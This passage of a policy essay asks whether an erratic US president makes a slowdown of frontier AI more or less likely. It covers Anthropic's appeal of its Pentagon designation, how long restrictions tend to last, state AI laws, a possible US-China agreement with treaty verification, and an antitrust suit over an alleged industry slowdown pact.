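Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018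 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

None of this slowed the development of more powerful AI. The designation kept Claude out of military systems and punished a company for refusing to drop two limits on Claude's use. The episode is therefore a reason to doubt premise 5, the claim that a president's harmful surprises won't outweigh the helpful ones.

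Some kinds of restriction leave officials less room to single out a company. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power would apply to every frontier company equally, while officials could use case-by-case judgments of risk against a company they disliked. A president who bans one model by private letter has even more room to single out a company, because nobody outside the government can check the reasons.

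### Do companies learn to hide risks?

A company that saw what happened to Anthropic might decide to tell the government less. It could do so because developers largely control what outsiders learn about their models. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers this the most revealing line in his September essay.

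So far, Anthropic has mostly been open. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and it has begun working with them. Amodei acknowledged that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. In November he proposed laws that would require companies to disclose serious incidents and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, as he had in his June essay.

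The evidence on safety commitments is more mixed. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use, which led to a long court fight. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held Mythos back for four months. But by November Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That casts some doubt on how much it had slowed down, though competition and better research tools could explain the speed without government pressure.

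Anthropic's behavior is also weak evidence of how other companies would behave. Amodei writes that many employees joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so openness about risks helps it recruit. A company without that reputation has less to gain from disclosing risks and could lose a product by doing so. There is no good evidence that any developer has concealed a danger because of what the government did to Anthropic, but successful concealment would leave little evidence. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, warned that other firms could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

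The threat of a ban might also make companies cooperate earlier, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether a company expects honesty to protect it. If officials said beforehand which test results would delay a release, a developer could fix the problem and expect permission to go ahead. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler made a related point in Fortune (2026) about the companies' own decisions, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

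### Slowing down by accident

An erratic president might also slow AI without meaning to. Tariffs could make hardware more expensive, immigration rules could drive away researchers, or a crisis over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

Tariffs on hardware could slow AI development. In an invented example, hardware makes up half the cost of a data center, and a 25 percent tariff raises hardware prices by the full 25 percent. The data center then costs 12.5 percent more, so the same budget buys about 11 percent less computing power. A company whose computing power normally doubles every year would reach any given level about two months late. Dangerous capabilities would be delayed by less than that, because better methods can partly make up for fewer chips. Companies could also build abroad, and developers in China would not pay the tariff. Alignment researchers, too, would have less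 computing power.

The loss of foreign researchers would have similar drawbacks. If people working on alignment left at the same rate as people making models more capable, the balance between the two groups would stay the same. Some would take their knowledge to companies in other countries. As AI systems do more of the research, losing human researchers would slow development less, while leaving fewer people to check what the systems are doing.

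A Taiwan crisis could cause a much longer delay, because companies worldwide depend on the island's chip factories. But they could keep training models on the chips they already have, and a government at war would have strong reasons to use those chips for military work. A war could also bring the US and China, both nuclear powers, into direct conflict. It would probably end the cooperation the two countries have started on AI, including the incident hotline that Amodei credits the White House with establishing. The AI Futures Project's hopeful example assumes that companies use a year of slower progress to work on safety under outside supervision, which would be much harder to arrange during a war.

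## Would a restriction last, and would others trust it?

Premise 4 of the variance argument is that a sudden restriction would last long enough to matter, since researchers can use the extra time only if the slowdown lasts. This condition is hard to meet because the chance of a reversal adds up over time. A measure with a 10 percent chance of ending each year has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years (0.9⁵), and with a 30 percent yearly chance, that falls to 17 percent. These yearly chances are invented, and real ones would vary because some kinds of measure are much easier to end than others.

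### How measures end

| Kind of measure | Who can end it | Example | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president or a successor, with a signature | Biden's order on AI | Almost 15 months, until Trump revoked it |
| Agency letter | The agency, with another letter | The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models | 18 days |
| Published agency rule | The agency, with a new rule | The chip controls of October 2022 | More than four years, with many changes |
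| Voluntary agreement | Any party, by leaving | Government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, agreed in August 2024 | More than two years |
| State statute | The state legislature, a court or Congress | California's SB 53 | In force for 11 months |
| Federal statute | Congress, usually with the president's signature, or a court | None on catastrophic AI risk | – |
| Treaty | In practice, usually the president | None on catastrophic AI risk | – |

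Voluntary testing has outlasted Biden's binding order. Companies learn about flaws in their models and officials learn what the models can do, so neither side had much reason to stop when the administration changed. The White House Accord is only about two months old, so it is too early to say whether it will last.

The chip controls have lasted because both parties support them. Trump loosened them by approving sales of the H200, but Bessent said in November 2026 that this was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

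Treaties often last for decades, but a president can usually leave one without asking the Senate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, was in force for 31 years before Trump's first administration withdrew in 2019. The Iran nuclear agreement was only a political commitment, which Barack Obama never sent to the Senate as a treaty. Trump abandoned it less than three years after the countries reached it.

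A restriction imposed by Trump might be more likely to survive a change of party in the White House than the same restriction imposed by a Democrat. Biden kept Trump's limits on Chinese chip companies and added to them, while Trump canceled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. A Democrat who took office in 2029 might therefore keep a Trump ban on dangerous models. But the ban would first have to last through the rest of Trump's term, and the June order lasted less than three weeks.

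### Rules from the states

The most durable rules on frontier models now come from states. California adopted SB 53 a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

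New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

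These duties mostly concern disclosure and auditing. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. So far, the rules most likely to last are mild, and the one measure that took a frontier model off the market ended quickly.

Federal policy probably both encouraged and obstructed the state laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 while Biden's order was in force, and signed SB 53 eight months after Trump revoked the order. The gap in federal rules may have made a state law seem more necessary. But SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, so he might have signed it under Biden too.

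The administration's campaign against state rules did not stop the other two laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month that Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Illinois followed in July 2026. The campaign probably had more effect in Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republican lawmakers had more to lose by defying Trump. The campaign was also one of the administration's steadier policies, so federal unpredictability did little to help or hurt the states. The main threat to their laws is a federal statute that would override them, and the Senate has already rejected one attempt to pass one.

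### Support from one party or both

A law backed by only one party is at risk of repeal when the other takes power. The risk is smaller for these laws in California, New York and Illinois, because Democrats run all three states and usually stay in power there. It is serious at the federal level, where the presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025.

One way to make a restriction more likely to last is to find sponsors from both parties before supporting any bill. An executive order can't have sponsors, and it may make later measures harder to pass by making the subject partisan. That could do more harm than good if the order itself does little, as with Biden's reporting requirement, which needed stronger rules to follow it.

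But waiting for both parties may take too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He points out that AI could barely program four years earlier and now writes most of the leading companies' code.

Advocates could also draft a bill, win some support from both parties and wait for a crisis to make it urgent. The events of 2026 were a reasonable test of that plan. Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed people in both parties, yet by early December Congress had not passed a comprehensive law. It still could, and lawmakers with a bill ready would have a head start. But if the shortest AI timelines are right, a year of negotiation might use up most of the time left.

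### Would China believe a promise?

State and federal laws can't stop a developer in China. That would take an agreement, and Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step toward one during Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for AI incidents. Nearly seven weeks later, the channel was still under development. Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how alerts would work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He said the governments also planned to share their methods for testing advanced models before release.

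Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging, although their disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

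Xi was willing to talk even after seeing the US impose and then lift the H20 ban, which is some evidence against the view that no one would make a deal with Trump. But these agreements require little of either country, so neither would lose much if the other broke them. They also didn't clearly need an unconventional president, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

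China would lose much more from a pause if the US abandoned it. Let *b* be the benefit to China of a year in which both countries hold back, and *c* the loss to China if it holds back while the US starts again. If *p* is the chance that the US reverses itself, joining is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c*, which simplifies to *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*). If the loss is four times the benefit, China should join only if it thinks the chance of an American reversal is below 20 percent. If the two are equal, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

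An agreement can therefore work between countries that don't trust each other, as long as a reversal would do limited damage. Countries usually limit the damage through inspections. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would not require countries to take each other's word. Countries would ban large training runs, put their AI chips in facilities that an international agency could monitor, and let each other request inspections of suspicious sites.

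Finding the chips looks feasible at large sites, because a big data center uses as much electricity as a town. Scher also estimates, speculatively, that only about three factories in the world make the main component of advanced AI chips. But his draft covers clusters as small as the equivalent of eight Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000 and be much harder to find.

It is also hard to tell what the chips are doing, and Scher describes three methods for checking. Chips could report their own work, but a government that owned them might tamper with them. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, because a large training run has to move far more data between groups than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of the work a country had declared, to see whether the results matched. Research on all three methods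 is at an early stage, and Scher considers the treaty's ban on AI research even harder to verify.

Inspections can show whether the US is complying today but not whether the president will withdraw next month. If he did, they would let China find out quickly and restart its own program. A required notice period would also give China warning. The missile treaty that Trump left in 2019 required six months' notice, about as long as the US lead over China, which the AI Futures Project estimates at 4 to 8 months. With both protections, a US reversal would harm China less, so China could tolerate a less predictable partner.

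In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue instead that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because cheating would mean racing toward its own destruction. On this view, *c* in the formula would be close to zero, because China would be no worse off for having paused first if an American superintelligence would kill everyone.

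This argument would make a president's character almost irrelevant, but only if leaders were nearly certain of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Neither Trump nor Xi has acted as if the odds were much worse than that. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the treaty's members enforce it, by military force if necessary, which would again require other countries to believe a president's warnings.

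### Nixon and China

A president whom the right trusts has a clear advantage in getting such a deal through the Senate. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, and neither party has that many seats. A Democratic president would have to win over a large group of Republicans, many of whom might suspect the president of weakness toward China. A Republican president with a record of toughness could ask them to trust the president's judgment, and would probably get most Democrats' votes too.

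The history of arms control moderately supports this argument. The Senate voted 88 to 2 for Nixon's treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defenses, and 71 to 26 for Obama's New START treaty with Russia, with 13 Republicans in favor. So a Democrat could also get a treaty approved, though with fewer votes to spare, and the parties have moved further apart since then.

But the argument assumes that the right needs persuading, and on AI many of its voters don't. By May 2026, a large majority of Republican voters already wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The resistance comes more from companies, and from officials who see AI as a race with China. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, acknowledges "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". Miotti also points out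 that both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. With support from both right and left, a deal might not need a president with Nixon's credibility on the right.

Nixon's opening to China is also a poor model for a sudden decision. Nixon secretly sent Henry Kissinger to Beijing about seven months before his own visit, to find out what each side could accept. The visit produced a joint communiqué, which the next president could have ignored. The opening lasted because Gerald Ford continued the policy and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, established full diplomatic relations in 1979.

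China and the United States both wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and that interest would outlast Nixon, so China did not have to rely on his character. An AI agreement might hold for a similar reason if Chinese leaders came to believe that most Americans feared the technology. They might then find polls of American voters more reassuring than Trump's promises.

### Allies and customers

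A pause would also need the cooperation of countries that supply the chip industry. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. If Washington wanted ASML to refuse orders as part of a pause, the Dutch government would have to believe that the policy would last, because otherwise ASML would lose sales for nothing. The June order made the United States look less reliable, because it cut off customers in allied countries without warning, on the same terms as customers in China.

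Customers who switch are better evidence of demand for alternatives than the complaints from France and the marketing from Japan that followed the order. Many, including some in the US, have switched to Chinese models with downloadable weights. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

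Their report attributes the trend to low prices, easy customization and good performance. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on an Alibaba model, eight months before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Distrust of Washington therefore can't have started the trend, though the June order may have given companies another reason to join it. Either way, the next restriction will have less effect, because the Commerce Department can't recall a model that a company has already downloaded.

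China has been slow to depend on American chips again. Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and explained that Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before Trump took office, so its reluctance is only partly a response to him. But Chinese buyers lost access to one American chip for three months in 2025, which gives them good reason not to plan around another.

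### Could the companies agree among themselves?

American companies face a similar problem. A company that slows down falls behind unless its competitors slow down too, and a formal agreement among them may be illegal. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies or at least enabled them. He thought officials would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.

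Six days after the essay appeared, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of subscriptions. The case relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want a court order against the slowdown and triple damages, and they hope to represent paid subscribers nationwide.

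Their evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports. They describe an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that the companies went ahead anyway.

The obvious weakness in the case is that several executives can say slower development would be good without agreeing to anything. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But that work could have been sharing safety research rather than setting a pace. A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November, is much safer from this kind of suit.

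The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that leaving safety to private agreements between powerful companies could let AI "spin out of human control". Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Competitors could reasonably suspect that an agreed slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead.

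A friendly president's promise alone would not protect the companies from antitrust suits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had tacitly approved it. The Justice Department can decide not to bring a case, but private plaintiffs can still sue, generally within four years. They could challenge a September 2026 agreement until September 2030, about 20 months after Trump leaves office. The next administration could also take a different view of the agreement.

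Congress could pass an exemption, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that they welcomed guidance from regulators instead. Guidance would clarify which safety conversations are legal, but probably wouldn't protect an agreement to limit training.

The Defense Production Act's antitrust defense for voluntary agreements may already protect companies better than an informal promise, because it comes from a statute and depends less on the president's continued goodwill. But the companies would need the administration's approval before they could start coordinating, and Trump denounced a conspiracy against AI two days after Amodei proposed a slowdown. If the president later withdrew approval, the companies would probably keep their defense for past coordination, but they would have to stop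 coordinating or risk another lawsuit.
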